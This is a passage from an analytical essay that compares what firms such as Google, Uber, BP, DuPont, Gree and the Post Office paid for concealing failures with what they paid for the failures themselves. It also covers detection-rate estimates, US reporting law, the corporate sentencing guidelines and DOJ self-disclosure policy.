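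The Google case separates the cost of concealment from the cost of the accident about as cleanly as real cases can. At Boeing and Takata the same payment could be counted as either, but here users sued over the bug and investors sued over its concealment. Nobody died, there was no recall, and the repair was quick. Alphabet's shares might have fallen just as far if it had announced the bug in April, but then no investor could have complained of buying them on false information. The users' $7.5 million settlement also covers a second bug, which exposed data from 52.5 million accounts and which Google disclosed that December, so if anything that figure overstates the cost of the first.

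The ratio is not a reliable general rule, because shareholders' losses grow with the size of the company and have little to do with the harm from the bug. Lawyers counted about 114 million Alphabet shares whose owners could claim, so $350 million is about $3 a share. A small firm with the same bug and the same silence would have paid its investors far less. According to The D&O Diary, a blog about lawsuits against company directors, the largest previous investor settlement over a cybersecurity breach was $149 million, paid by the credit agency Equifax. Google's settlement was larger even though thieves had broken into Equifax and nobody had broken into Google.

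Alphabet denied wrongdoing, and no court found that it had deceived anyone. Smith said Google's privacy office had considered the kind of data involved, whether Google could tell which users to notify, whether anyone had misused the data and whether users could do anything about it, and had concluded that none of these called for a notice. If that is right, Google may not have owed its users the information, and keeping quiet towards them would not count as concealment. Investors were in a different position because Alphabet had told them its risks were unchanged. Ikuta's court let the case go ahead on the two quarterly reports that said this and threw out the claims about ten other statements. The statement about risks left Alphabet exposed because the rule against misleading investors does not cover pure silence, as the Supreme Court later made clear in *Macquarie*.

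The 47-to-1 ratio overstates how certain it is that Alphabet would have done better to disclose the bug in April. The executives were watching Facebook, which had just lost about $75 billion in market value, although its shares recovered within a couple of months. Alphabet's six-month delay cost it $357.5 million after it was caught, which is small next to a loss of that size. But Pichai still ended up testifying before Congress that December.

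### Uber

In 2016, hackers stole the details of 57 million Uber customers and 600,000 drivers, by much the same route as in a smaller breach in 2014. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, had been investigating Uber's data security since the 2014 breach. Joseph Sullivan, Uber's chief security officer and a former federal prosecutor, had already testified to the FTC about how the company encrypted its data.

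The appeals judge McKeown recounts in *United States of America v. Joseph Sullivan* (2025) that nobody at Uber told the FTC about the breach. Sullivan and some of his staff tracked down the hackers and paid them $100,000 to delete the data and sign a non-disclosure agreement. The agreement described the theft as research under Uber's "bug bounty" programme, which rewarded outsiders for reporting security flaws. Sullivan kept approving statements to the FTC that Uber's data was encrypted, although the breach had shown that some of it was not. When Dara Khosrowshahi became chief executive in 2017, Sullivan told him that the hackers had not downloaded any data. Khosrowshahi found out the truth, fired Sullivan and made the breach public about a year after it happened.

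In 2018 Uber paid $148 million to settle with all 50 states and the District of Columbia. The states accused it of both protecting the data badly and failing to notify the people affected. The settlement did not divide the sum between the two, so their penalties cannot be compared. The late notice must account for a good part of the sum, since having data stolen is not in itself an offence. The FTC's response is a little more informative. It had already agreed terms with Uber over the 2014 breach, but it withdrew them when it learned of the second breach and imposed stricter reporting duties. Neither the original terms nor the revised ones included a fine.

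Sullivan was punished more heavily than any executive in the other cases here. Prosecutors charged no GM employees, and a jury acquitted the only Boeing pilot they put on trial. A jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of misprision of a felony, which means knowing about a serious crime and concealing it. In 2023 a judge sentenced him to three years' probation, according to The Record's *Appellate court upholds sentence for former Uber cyber executive Joe Sullivan*.

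Sullivan's appeal failed in March 2025. He argued that the hackers had committed no crime for him to conceal, because Uber had authorised their access in the non-disclosure agreement. The court replied that a company cannot make a break-in lawful by giving permission afterwards. Sullivan also argued that he had no personal duty to tell the FTC anything. The court did not decide whether he had one, but Uber did. The judges reasoned that if the jury found that Sullivan withheld the breach to obstruct the FTC, it must realistically also have found that he caused Uber to break its duty. A security chief at another company who prevents it from reporting a breach would therefore have a poor defence in saying that reporting was the company's job.

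In November 2025 the court refused to rehear the case. Sullivan asked the Supreme Court to hear it in March 2026, and in May the government urged the justices to decline in its *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (Sauer, Duva and Laing, 2026).

### CrowdStrike

The security company CrowdStrike caused far more disruption than Google or Uber but admitted its mistake almost at once. Early on 19 July 2024 it sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks around the world. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, and its chief executive, George Kurtz, publicly confirmed the cause later that morning. Five days later the company published a preliminary account of the failure, and it followed with a full technical analysis on 6 August.

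CrowdStrike was sued despite its candour. Delta Air Lines, which had cancelled about 7,000 flights and put its losses at around $500 million, took it to court, and in May 2025 a judge in Georgia allowed the main claims to go ahead. Shareholders sued within two weeks of the outage. CrowdStrike had not hidden the outage, so they accused it of having exaggerated beforehand how carefully it tested its software. A firm that reports a failure promptly can still face a claim for deception if it had boasted about its safety.

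CrowdStrike's honesty is also a weaker example than it seems, because the company had very little to gain from lying. Millions of computers had crashed at once, and customers traced the crashes to its update within hours. By contrast, users could not see any trace of Google's bug, and Uber's hackers had signed a promise to keep quiet. CrowdStrike could have hidden little except why the update was faulty, and outside engineers were already analyzing the file to find out.

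## When does concealment cost less than the failure, or nothing?

Guidant and Alphabet paid more for concealing faults than for the faults themselves, but BP's penalties for understating the Deepwater Horizon oil spill came to about 1% of what the spill cost it. Some organisations have paid nothing for withholding information, for reasons that range from a lenient regulator to a low maximum penalty in law.

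### The harm is enormous

On 20 April 2010 a blowout on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling a well for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 men. Oil flowed from the seabed for 87 days. BP could hide only the size of the spill. According to the SEC (2012), BP told investors in three filings between 29 April and 4 May that about 5,000 barrels a day were escaping. It already had at least five higher estimates by the first filing, and its own data showed a potential flow as high as 146,000 barrels a day. Executives dismissed outsiders' higher figures as scaremongering. A government task force later estimated the flow at 52,700 to 62,200 barrels a day.

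BP also misled Congress. It admitted that a senior executive withheld documents from a congressional inquiry and manipulated estimates to make the flow look smaller (U.S. Department of Justice, *BP Exploration and Production Inc. Pleads Guilty*). A judge dismissed the charge that the executive, David Rainey, had obstructed Congress, partly because the defence could not make members of Congress testify, and he was acquitted of lying at trial (Fox Business, *Ex-BP Executive Found Not Guilty of Lying in Oil Spill*).

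BP paid $525 million to the SEC for misleading investors, $175 million to shareholders who accused it of understating the spill (Fortune, 2016), and $500,000 for obstructing Congress. Concealment therefore cost it about $700 million, compared with a total cost for the spill that BP (2018) put at $65.8 billion before tax in its annual report for 2017.

Unlike Toyota, GM, Takata and Boeing, BP paid more for the failure than for the concealment even in fines alone, because negligently spilling oil is itself a crime. The Environmental Law Institute's *BP Criminal Plea Agreement Fact Sheet* (2013) lists criminal fines of $1.15 billion for polluting the water, $100 million for killing birds and $5.5 million for the deaths of the 11 men. BP later agreed to a $5.5 billion civil penalty for the pollution, according to Fortune (2015). Together, these came to about 13 times its fines for concealment.

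The fine for misleading Congress was so small because $500,000 is the usual maximum for a company convicted of a felony in US federal court. BP paid the same amount for each of the 11 deaths. A court can exceed the maximum by basing the fine on the money someone gained or lost through the crime, which is how the pollution fine reached $1.15 billion. Halliburton, the contractor that had cemented the well, paid even less for destroying evidence. It pleaded guilty to deleting computer models of the cement job, and a judge accepted the plea and a fine of $200,000, the most the law allowed, Insurance Journal reported. In 2014 Halliburton agreed to pay about $1.1 billion to settle most of the claims against it over the spill itself.

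An honest estimate would not have saved BP much of the $65.8 billion, because the oil was already escaping. But a low estimate could have saved it a lot if people had kept believing it, because the maximum civil penalty under the Clean Water Act depends on the number of barrels spilled. A judge put the spill at 3.19 million barrels, so BP's $5.5 billion penalty works out at about $1,700 a barrel. At 5,000 barrels a day for 87 days, the same rate would have made the penalty about $750 million.

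So the false figure could have saved BP about $4.75 billion, nearly seven times what the company paid for using it. Nobody has proved that BP understated the flow for this reason. But on these numbers, doing so would have been cheaper on average unless the chance of exposure was above about 87%. Exposure was in fact close to certain, because the government had every reason to measure the leak itself.

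### The regulator declines to punish

Zolgensma is a gene therapy for spinal muscular atrophy, which in its most severe form usually kills children or leaves them on a ventilator by the age of two. A single dose costs $2.1 million. Its maker, AveXis, belongs to the Swiss drug company Novartis. On 14 March 2019, someone at AveXis alleged that the company had manipulated data from mouse tests that were part of its application to the FDA. Novartis confirmed the allegation internally but decided to investigate further before telling the FDA, according to Fierce Pharma's *FDA lets Novartis off the hook in Zolgensma data manipulation*. The FDA approved Zolgensma on 24 May, unaware of the allegation. AveXis told the agency on 28 June (SMA News Today's *FDA Issues No Fines for Data Problems in Zolgensma’s Application*).

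According to RAPS, a society for people who work in medical regulation, an FDA official wrote that the agency would still have approved Zolgensma if it had known about the data manipulation, but not by its target date of 31 May. In August the FDA said publicly that it might seek civil or criminal penalties. Novartis's shares fell 4% within hours, according to The BMJ. The following March the FDA closed the case without any penalty (Brennan, 2020, *FDA Closes Zolgensma Data Manipulation Case Without Any Regulatory Action*).

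Novartis probably gained from its silence. BioPharma Dive (2020) reported 2019 Zolgensma sales of $361 million, or about $50 million for each month after approval. If the FDA had delayed its decision by three months, Novartis might have lost or postponed about $150 million in sales.

The FDA said little about why it let the matter go. It had found no sign that anyone had altered data from human patients, and it still considered the therapy safe and effective. Novartis had dismissed two senior AveXis executives, one of whom denied wrongdoing through his lawyer. Novartis had also promised to tell the FDA within five business days about any credible allegation of false data in a pending application. AveXis had reported the problem itself, though 15 weeks late. The Zolgensma case shows that a firm can delay bad news past a valuable deadline without being penalized. It is weaker evidence about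 firms that keep lying until someone exposes them.

### The fine is small beside the profit

DuPont used the chemical PFOA to make Teflon at a plant in West Virginia. In 1981 it had a blood test showing that PFOA had passed from a pregnant worker to her fetus. Later it found the chemical in public drinking water near the plant. American law requires chemical companies to tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) promptly about evidence of a substantial risk to health. But the EPA learned of these findings only in 2001, from Robert Bilott, a lawyer who had obtained DuPont's internal documents while suing the company over a farmer's dying cattle.

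In December 2005 DuPont settled with the EPA for $16.5 million, including a $10.25 million penalty, with the rest going to environmental projects. The EPA called the penalty the largest civil administrative penalty it had ever obtained. DuPont did not admit liability. The journalist Nathaniel Rich wrote in the New York Times Magazine in 2016 that the settlement was less than 2% of DuPont's 2005 profits from PFOA, which is about a week's worth. The settlement comes to about $800,000 for each of the 20 years DuPont stayed silent.

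The failure eventually cost far more. In 2017 DuPont and Chemours, the company it had created to take over its Teflon business, agreed to pay $671 million, about 40 times the EPA settlement, to settle about 3,550 lawsuits by people who blamed PFOA for their illnesses. Some of that may have been a cost of concealment, since people went on drinking the water while DuPont kept its findings to itself. But DuPont paid more than 35 years after the blood test, when the managers who had kept quiet in 1981 were unlikely to still be there to answer for it.

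### The law sets a lower price on falsehood

EU competition law caps fines for giving regulators false or misleading information at 1% of a company's annual worldwide turnover, compared with 10% for the main violations, such as forming a cartel or completing a merger without permission.

Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp, announced at $19 billion, fell under the lower limit. During the European Commission's review in 2014, Facebook said it had no reliable way to match its users' accounts with their WhatsApp accounts automatically. Two years later WhatsApp announced that it might link users' phone numbers to their Facebook profiles. The Commission found that such matching had already been possible in 2014 and that Facebook staff had known it. In May 2017 it fined Facebook €110 million, about 0.4% of the company's turnover. It let the merger stand because its approval had also considered what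 would happen if Facebook could match the accounts. Facebook therefore paid nothing for any underlying violation, so there is no second penalty to compare with the fine.

The two limits can give a company an incentive to lie about a serious violation. Suppose the violation would bring the full fine of 10% of turnover, and the company would pay another 1% if the Commission discovered that it had lied. Lying is then cheaper on average unless the chance of detection is above about 91%. Real cases are rarely this simple. The first member to report a cartel can escape the fine altogether, which makes honesty much cheaper, but a company that cannot get that immunity has little reason to fear the extra 1%. The EU's AI Act also sets a lower maximum fine for giving false information than for breaking its main rules.

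Meta, Facebook's parent company, was fined far more for a data breach than for reporting it badly. In September 2018 attackers used a flaw in Facebook's software to get into about 29 million accounts, about 3 million of them in Europe. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises Meta for the EU, fined it €251 million in December 2024. Only €11 million was for reporting failures: €8 million for an incomplete notice to the regulator and €3 million for inadequate records of the breach. The other €240 million was for designing the system without proper protection for users' data.

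The regulator chose to make the fines so different. European data protection law sets the same maximum, 2% of turnover, for the faulty notice and the faulty design, but the regulator fined Meta about 22 times as much for the design. It had good reason to be lenient about the notice. Meta had reported the breach within days of discovering it, and a company can file an incomplete notice without knowingly withholding anything. If Meta didn't knowingly withhold information, the €11 million was a fine for bad paperwork, and we can infer little from it about how the regulator would punish a lie.

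### The concealer is a public body

The government owns the British Post Office, but independent subpostmasters run most of its branches. From 1999 the Post Office made them use Horizon, an accounting system built by the Japanese company Fujitsu. Bugs in Horizon made it look as if money was missing from branches. Courts convicted more than 900 people based on Horizon's figures, and the Post Office brought most of the prosecutions itself.

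The Post Office insisted for years that Horizon was reliable. In July 2013 a barrister advised it that a Fujitsu engineer who had given evidence in its prosecutions had failed to mention bugs he knew about. The Post Office did not disclose that advice to the people appealing against their convictions until 2020. In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, calling the prosecutions "an affront to the conscience of the court". Parliament overturned hundreds more with a special law in 2024.

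By October 2025 the government had paid the victims more than £1.2 billion. Much of this was arguably a cost of concealment, because courts that had known about the bugs would have had little reason to convict anyone on Horizon's figures alone. Taxpayers bore that cost, and they would also have paid most of any fine on the Post Office. Paula Vennells, who ran the Post Office from 2012 to 2019, lost a royal honour. By that October the police were investigating several people, but prosecutors had charged nobody, and the public inquiry had not yet published its final conclusions about who was to blame.

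An organisation's losses deter its managers from concealing a failure only if the managers share in those losses or answer to someone who does. The Post Office's total losses therefore overstate how much reason its managers had to be honest. Managers at private companies can also escape the consequences, as they may have done at DuPont, but shareholders at least lose money and can replace them, whereas the taxpayers who bear the Post Office's losses can do very little.

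### The cover-ups nobody counts

Every organisation mentioned so far got caught or confessed. Nobody can list the successful cover-ups, but economists have tried to estimate how many there are. In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) based their estimate on the collapse of Arthur Andersen, then one of the five big American accounting firms. Andersen had audited Enron, an energy company that was found in late 2001 to have falsified its accounts. All of Andersen's other clients came under suspicion and had to hire new auditors, who had good reason to check the old accounts. Journalists and investors betting on a fall in share prices also scrutinised these companies.

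This gave the three economists two groups of companies to compare. Between December 2001 and the end of 2003, 353 large companies that Andersen had audited faced unusually close scrutiny, while 2,404 others faced closer to the normal amount. The study counted only frauds that had begun before the scandal, so the prospect of this scrutiny could not have deterred companies from starting them.

Suppose that 6 in every 100 former Andersen clients are found to have committed fraud, but only 2 in every 100 of the other companies. If fraud was equally common in both groups and close scrutiny uncovered all of it among Andersen's former clients, then 6 in every 100 of the other companies also committed fraud, and normal scrutiny caught a third of them. In general, the detection probability is the rate of exposed fraud among the other companies divided by the rate among Andersen's former clients.

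Dyck and colleagues' estimate of the probability of detection depends on what counts as fraud. It was 29% for securities fraud that auditors uncovered, 34% for companies that had to correct their accounts for more than clerical errors, 47% for securities fraud in general, and 52% for cases in which the SEC took action over a company's accounts. They trusted the first two measures most because a new auditor is most likely to find that kind of misconduct. Combining those two gave 33%, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%.

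Before the scandal, Andersen's clients were no more likely than other companies to be caught in fraud or to show the usual warning signs in their accounts. This supports the assumption that fraud was equally common in both groups, despite Andersen's reputation. The other assumption, that close scrutiny uncovered every fraud, is almost certainly false. If some of the former Andersen clients' frauds stayed hidden, the true detection probability is below 33%. The extra scrutiny doesn't seem to have merely exposed frauds early that would have come out anyway. If it had, fewer should have surfaced among the former Andersen clients afterwards, but the two groups had similar rates of exposed fraud between 2004 and 2006.

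In an average year between 1998 and 2005, about 3.4% of large American companies were committing securities fraud that was later caught. If about 33% of such frauds are caught, that suggests a true share of about 10%. Other methods give similar results. *Fraud Power Laws*, a study of misstated accounts, cites estimates that between 10% and 22% of firms misreport each year.

A large penalty deters much less when the chance of detection is one in three. The table shows what some penalties for concealment would have cost on average, across the range of detection probabilities that Dyck and colleagues estimated.

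| Firm | Paid for concealment | Average cost at 24% | Average cost at 33% | Average cost at 45% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toyota | $1,270m | $305m | $419m | $572m |
| Alphabet (Google+) | $350m | $84m | $116m | $158m |
| Guidant | $313m | $75m | $103m | $141m |
| DuPont | $16.5m | $4m | $5m | $7m |

If concealment has a one-in-three chance of being detected, reporting is cheaper on average only when being caught costs more than three times as much as reporting. Toyota's penalties would have been well above that threshold. Boeing's would have fallen just short, at about 2.8 times what the company saved on simulator training. Boeing's deception became ruinous because of the crashes and the grounding of the 737 MAX.

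The one-in-three figure comes from cases of false accounts at large American companies more than 20 years ago. The companies settled nearly all of these cases, so no court established that they had meant to deceive anyone. For product safety, the figure is only a rough guess. It may be too low for a car or a drug that injures people, because victims sue and their lawyers demand documents, as Brooke Melton's parents did with GM. It may be too high for a fault like Google's, which left no victims to complain.

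### Why the exposed cases mislead

The hidden failures are probably not much like the reported ones, because firms have the strongest reason to hide whatever would hurt them most to admit. This difference makes the missing cases matter more.

Suppose 100 firms each have a minor fault that would cost $10 million to report, another 100 each have a serious fault that would cost $100 million, and the law adds no penalty for hiding a fault. The firms with minor faults report them. The others hide theirs, and a third of them get caught and pay the same $100 million they would have paid for reporting. A researcher who compares the public cases will find that firms that reported paid $10 million and firms that hid paid $100 million. That difference comes entirely from the severity of the faults, but it makes hiding look as if it raised the cost tenfold. Including those never caught, the firms that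 hid their faults paid about $33 million each on average, so hiding saved them two thirds of the cost.

This bias makes honesty look more advantageous than it is when hidden failures are compared with disclosed ones. The bias has limits, because the worst accidents are often impossible to hide, as BP found, and the failures that are most damaging to admit are not always the most harmful, as with Google's bug.

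Famous cases are also unusually large, so they are a poor guide to what a typical firm with a typical fault should expect. According to *Fraud Power Laws*, the largest 20% of detected misstatements that inflated income account for 92% of the total amount misstated.

The labels on settlements are unreliable for a different reason. The two sides negotiate them. A company cares which offence it admits, because it can lose government contracts over some convictions and an admission of fraud helps anyone else suing it. It also cares what the payment is called, because American companies can usually deduct restitution from their taxable profits but not fines. At the current federal rate of 21%, a $100 million payment labelled restitution costs a profitable company $79 million after tax, while one labelled a fine costs the full $100 million. Prosecutors want a large total to announce, and they would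 rather not go to trial on a charge they might lose.

In BP's guilty plea, the label on a payment may not show which offense led to it. Of the $4 billion BP agreed to pay, $2.74 billion was for research and for restoring the Gulf coast. The court ordered these payments as conditions of probation, not as fines or compensation to particular victims. If prosecutors demanded more than the $500,000 fine because BP deceived Congress, the extra money must have been listed under another heading, and the published figures understate what the lie cost. Nobody outside the negotiations can tell whether this happened.

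Better data could correct much of this. A regulator could find out how many failures stay hidden, and how bad they are, by thoroughly inspecting randomly chosen firms and comparing the results with what the firms had reported. The IRS already uses random audits to estimate how much tax goes unpaid. Random inspection would also avoid the main weakness of the Arthur Andersen study, which had to rely on one scandal involving one kind of misconduct.

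Measuring how hiding a fault affects what a firm pays requires comparing firms that had the same fault but made different choices about hiding it. Manufacturers that bought the same defective part from one supplier would come close, such as the many carmakers that used Takata's inflators. A researcher with access to their files could work out when each carmaker first learned of the ruptures, when it told NHTSA and what it eventually paid, though the carmakers would still differ in size and in how many cars they had to recall.

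Regulators could also publish the cases they close without a penalty, including those that firms reported themselves. Many of these cases never become public, so researchers see too few of the firms that were treated leniently, whether honest or not. When prosecutors settle a case, they could state the penalty they would have sought for each offence before negotiations, and the penalty they would have accepted if the firm had come forward at the start.

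## Why does the law punish concealment more heavily than failure?

Toyota, GM and Takata paid fines only for concealment, while BP paid most of its fines for the oil spill itself. The difference comes largely from what American law treats as an offence.

### Selling a defective product is often legal

Under the federal vehicle safety statute, a carmaker that finds a safety defect must notify NHTSA, normally within five working days of deciding that the defect exists. It must then warn owners and repair the cars for free. The statute penalizes carmakers for failing to do these things. The main exception is a car that doesn't meet a specific federal standard, such as the rules on brakes or seat belts. Selling one is a violation in itself, unless the maker took reasonable care and had no reason to know the car didn't comply.

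Someone who deliberately misleads NHTSA about a defect that has killed or seriously injured people can also face up to 15 years in prison. Congress added a safe harbour, which protects people from some penalties if they did not know their false report would lead to an accident causing death or serious injury, and they correct it within a reasonable time.

The law on household products is similar. Companies must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) immediately if they have information that reasonably suggests a dangerous defect. Knowingly and wilfully failing to do so is a felony for individual managers as well as the company.

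Prosecutors first brought a criminal case against a company under this law almost 50 years after it was passed. The defendants were the Chinese appliance maker Gree and two of its subsidiaries, according to the Department of Justice's *Gree Appliance Companies Charged with Failure to Report Dangerous Dehumidifiers*. Gree admitted the facts in the Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement for Defendants Gree Electric Appliances, Inc. of Zhuhai* (2021). In July 2012 the chief executive of its American subsidiary, Gree USA, saw a video of a burning Gree dehumidifier and sent it to colleagues in China and Hong Kong. By September Gree's engineers had found two defects: the compressors could overheat, and the plastic did not meet the fire-resistance standard.

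In a meeting that the participants recorded on 19 September, a manager from Gree's Hong Kong subsidiary told Gree USA that the parent company wanted to delay any recall for six to nine months to protect sales. He said cool weather would prevent most fires in the meantime. He also urged Gree USA not to commission an outside test, because it would reveal the substandard plastic.

Gree first reported the fires to the CPSC in March 2013, without mentioning the defects, and recalled 2.2 million dehumidifiers that September. Customers have reported 450 fires and more than $19 million in property damage. The only charge against Gree was failure to report, and it agreed to pay $91 million, including $15.45 million it had already paid the CPSC.

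$39 million of the $91 million was forfeited earnings, covering everything Gree had made from distributing dehumidifiers between September 2012 and April 2013. Three quarters of that came from dehumidifiers without the defects. Prosecutors included those earnings because Gree had been able to keep selling both kinds by staying silent.

The recall may still have cost Gree more than the concealment did, since Gree USA's chief executive had warned that a recall could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. But Gree would have paid most of that even if it had reported the defects in September 2012, because it sold only about 87,000 of the defective machines from that month on. Gree later paid $91 million for the delay, which had gained it at most about $39 million in sales.

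### Accidents are rarely deliberate

Criminal law grades offences by the offender's state of mind. Someone who causes harm through carelessness usually faces a lighter sentence than someone who causes the same harm knowingly, and often has committed no crime. The Clean Water Act, for example, punishes lying about pollution more heavily than polluting negligently, but less heavily than polluting knowingly. A first offence of negligent pollution carries up to one year in prison, knowingly making a false statement in a report required by the Act up to two, and a first offence of knowing pollution up to three.

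Most industrial accidents involve carelessness at worst, whereas a false statement is a crime only if the speaker knows it is false. So people who compare the penalties for an accident and a lie are usually comparing a negligent act with a deliberate one. The gap in penalties should shrink or disappear when the failure was deliberate too, as when a manager sells a valve knowing it will crack.

Discovering a defect also changes how the law treats everything the firm does afterwards. Gree might have called its early dehumidifier sales an honest mistake, but not the sales it made after September 2012.

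The best evidence of what a firm knew often comes from employees who wanted to report the problem. In September 2012 Gree USA's chief executive wrote four emails saying that he planned to tell the authorities about the dehumidifiers, or would if the parent company did not act. In one he warned that anyone who withheld such information could face criminal prosecution. He then went along with the delay. His emails made it hard to argue that he had not understood the danger or his duty. In June 2025 a judge sentenced him and another former Gree USA executive to prison, one for 40 months and the other for 38. According to Retail Consumer Products Law, a legal blog, these were the first sentences in a criminal prosecution for failing to report under the product safety law.

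### Lies are easier to prove

To convict someone of causing a crash, prosecutors must show what broke, why it broke, who was responsible and how far that person fell short of proper care. The defence can hire engineers to dispute each step. A false statement is often easier to prove, because prosecutors need only the statement, the truth and some evidence that the speaker knew the statement was false, and they can often find all three in the company's own files.

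The laws against lying and destroying records are also broad. Section 1001 of the federal criminal code makes it a crime to knowingly and wilfully lie to a federal agency about something material, even if the speaker was not under oath. The penalty is up to five years in prison. A lie is material if it could have influenced the agency, even if it fooled nobody. Section 1519 covers destroying or falsifying records to obstruct a federal investigation, even one that has not started yet, and carries up to 20 years.

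A company can be convicted because one employee lied to a regulator, even if its directors didn't know about the lie. According to the Justice Department, a company is liable for an employee's crime if the employee was doing his job and meant at least partly to benefit the company. It can be guilty even if it had a policy against what he did. An employee who lies to a regulator is usually trying to help the company.

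The case of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, shows that a cover-up can be much easier to prosecute than the failure behind it. In 2002 a jury convicted the firm over the shredding of Enron documents, not over the audits that had missed Enron's fraud. Congress passed section 1519 that summer. In 2005, after Andersen had collapsed, the Supreme Court overturned the conviction because the judge had let the jury convict without finding that the firm knew it was doing wrong.

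Proving a lie can still be hard. Juries acquitted both the Boeing pilot and the BP executive whom prosecutors accused of lying.

Lawyers disagree about whether prosecutors should use these charges so freely. Stuart Green's *Uncovering the Cover-Up Crimes* (2005) treats perjury, false statements and obstruction as related offences that are wrong in themselves, because they interfere with the government's efforts to find out what happened. They can therefore be serious even if nobody proves an underlying crime. But Green also finds them morally ambiguous, since many people who lie to investigators are trying to protect themselves. That excuse is weaker for a company, which has no constitutional right to avoid incriminating itself.

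In *Al Capone's Revenge* (2005), Daniel Richman and William Stuntz object to prosecutors charging one crime in order to punish another that is harder to prove, as when the government convicted the gangster Al Capone of tax evasion. They argue that other gangsters learn from such cases to file their tax returns, and that voters cannot tell how well the government is dealing with organised crime.

Their objection has some force against the Boeing case. Prosecutors would probably never have charged the company over an outdated description in a training report if 346 people had not died. Yet they based the penalty on what Boeing had saved on simulator training. An engineer who reads the settlement learns to keep the FAA's training group informed, but not that letting one faulty sensor push a plane's nose down is dangerous.

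The objection is weaker in the Gree case because the silence itself was dangerous. People kept using dehumidifiers that Gree knew could catch fire. The duty to report exists to prevent that, so the charge described the wrong that prosecutors cared about.

### Regulators depend on what firms tell them

Regulators make decisions using test results and incident reports from the companies they supervise, since they do not design cars or run most drug trials themselves. When a company lies, the regulator may get more than one decision wrong, and it then has to question everything else the company has told it.

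This dependence may also explain why the government is lenient towards companies that tell it everything. Martinez (2020), in *The Government's Prioritization of Information Over Sanction*, argues that federal enforcers, whether deliberately or not, care more about getting information from companies than about punishing them severely. They press companies to share what they know, often accept closer oversight in place of a larger penalty, and often help keep investigations confidential.

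Companies that hide information can benefit from this leniency too. Martinez gives the example of Purdue Pharma, which made the opioid painkiller OxyContin. Prosecutors found that Purdue knew about significant abuse of the drug soon after its launch in 1996 and concealed it. They recommended felony charges against executives, but the Justice Department settled for less severe action. Purdue paid $600 million and kept selling the drug. In 2020 it pleaded guilty to further crimes over its opioid sales.

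### What honesty does to a fine

*Sentencing of Organizations*, the chapter on companies in the federal sentencing guidelines, builds these attitudes into a formula that judges use to calculate fines for fraud and many other crimes. The formula does not cover pollution or the safety of food, drugs and consumer products, so it did not determine what BP, Guidant or Gree paid.

A judge begins with a base fine, which is usually the largest of the company's gain, the victims' loss and an amount from a table. The judge then scores how culpable the company was:

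- Every company starts with 5 points.
- Obstructing the investigation, prosecution or sentencing adds 3.
- Reporting the offence takes off 5, if the company does so promptly, before exposure or an investigation is imminent, and then cooperates fully and accepts responsibility.
- A company with at least 5,000 employees gets another 5 if senior managers took part in the offence, condoned it or wilfully ignored it. Smaller companies get fewer.

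The score sets the minimum and maximum multipliers for the base fine. They are 0.05 and 0.2 at 0 points, 1 and 2 at 5 points, 1.6 and 3.2 at 8 points, and 2 and 4 at 10 points or more. The table applies these multipliers to a base fine of $10 million.

| What the company does | No senior managers involved | Senior managers involved, at least 5,000 employees |
|---|---|---|
| Reports promptly and cooperates | 0 points: $0.5m to $2m | 5 points: $10m to $20m |
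| Stays silent until caught | 5 points: $10m to $20m | 10 points: $20m to $40m |
| Stays silent, then obstructs | 8 points: $16m to $32m | 13 points: $20m to $40m |

If no senior managers were involved, the minimum fine for a company that obstructs is 32 times the minimum for one that reports. Most of this gap comes from the reward for reporting, which divides the minimum fine by 20, while obstruction multiplies it by only 1.6. The formula does not increase the fine for a company that just keeps quiet.

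For a very large company whose senior managers were involved, obstruction does not raise the fine range, because the multipliers stop rising at 10 points. The judge could still choose a fine near the top of the range, and prosecutors could charge the obstruction as a separate crime. But under the formula, the largest companies have less reason to be honest than small ones do, because even prompt reporting only halves their fine.

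An effective compliance programme (a company's system for preventing and detecting crime) can take off another 3 points, unless the company unreasonably delayed reporting the offence. In December 2026 the Justice Department issued guidance on how prosecutors will judge these programmes at companies that develop, deploy or use advanced AI, according to Compliance Week's *DOJ guidance sets the bar for what prosecutors expect from SI compliance* (2026).

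### Why a false logbook can end a pilot's career

The FAA treats dishonesty as a reason to doubt that someone should be flying at all. For many operating violations, such as straying from an air traffic control clearance, it suspends the pilot's licence for a fixed period. It generally revokes the licence if the pilot intentionally falsifies a logbook, maintenance record or medical form. A pilot whose licence is revoked must usually wait a year before applying for a new one, and has to qualify again from the beginning.

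The FAA can revoke a licence for a single false entry, even if every flight was safe. In *Hart v. McLucas* (1976), a federal appeals court said the FAA must prove that the statement was false and material, and that the person knew it was false. The FAA can also penalise omissions. In 2020 it clarified its penalties for repair stations that knowingly omit a material fact from their records to conceal it (FAA, 2022).

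Punishing concealment more heavily than failure makes sense for a regulator that cannot watch every flight or repair. A pilot who misjudges a clearance can learn from the mistake, and may avoid punishment by reporting it through a voluntary aviation scheme. If a mechanic signs for an inspection he never did, nobody can rely on his other signatures.

### What prosecutors offer firms that confess

Prosecutors can be more lenient than the sentencing guidelines because they can decide not to charge a company at all. The March 2026 policy offers this to companies that report their own crimes. It is based on the Department of Justice's *Criminal Division Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy*, whose May 2025 version made the same offer, but only in cases the Criminal Division handled.

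The 2026 policy made late confessions less valuable. Companies whose reports do not count as voluntary now get 50% to 75% off their fines, instead of a fixed 75%, according to *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* by the law firm Paul, Weiss. Under the 2025 policy, companies that never reported but cooperated once caught could get up to 50% off.

For the company with a $10 million base fine and no senior managers involved, full cooperation and acceptance of responsibility take off 2 points even without a timely report, which puts the bottom of its range at $6 million. A late confession would reduce that to between $1.5 million and $3 million. If the company instead waited for prosecutors to find out and then cooperated fully, it could also pay as little as $3 million. So once it has missed the chance to report in time, it may save little or nothing in fines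 by confessing before it is caught, though confessing does give it a better chance of avoiding a criminal charge and an outside monitor.

Paul, Weiss explain that telling only a regulator generally does not qualify as voluntary disclosure under the 2026 policy, although prosecutors may give some credit for it. A carmaker that reports a defect to NHTSA on time has met its duty under the vehicle safety law. But if it also discovers that an employee lied to NHTSA, it must tell the Justice Department about the lie to qualify under the policy. If nobody has broken the law, the policy gives the company no benefit.

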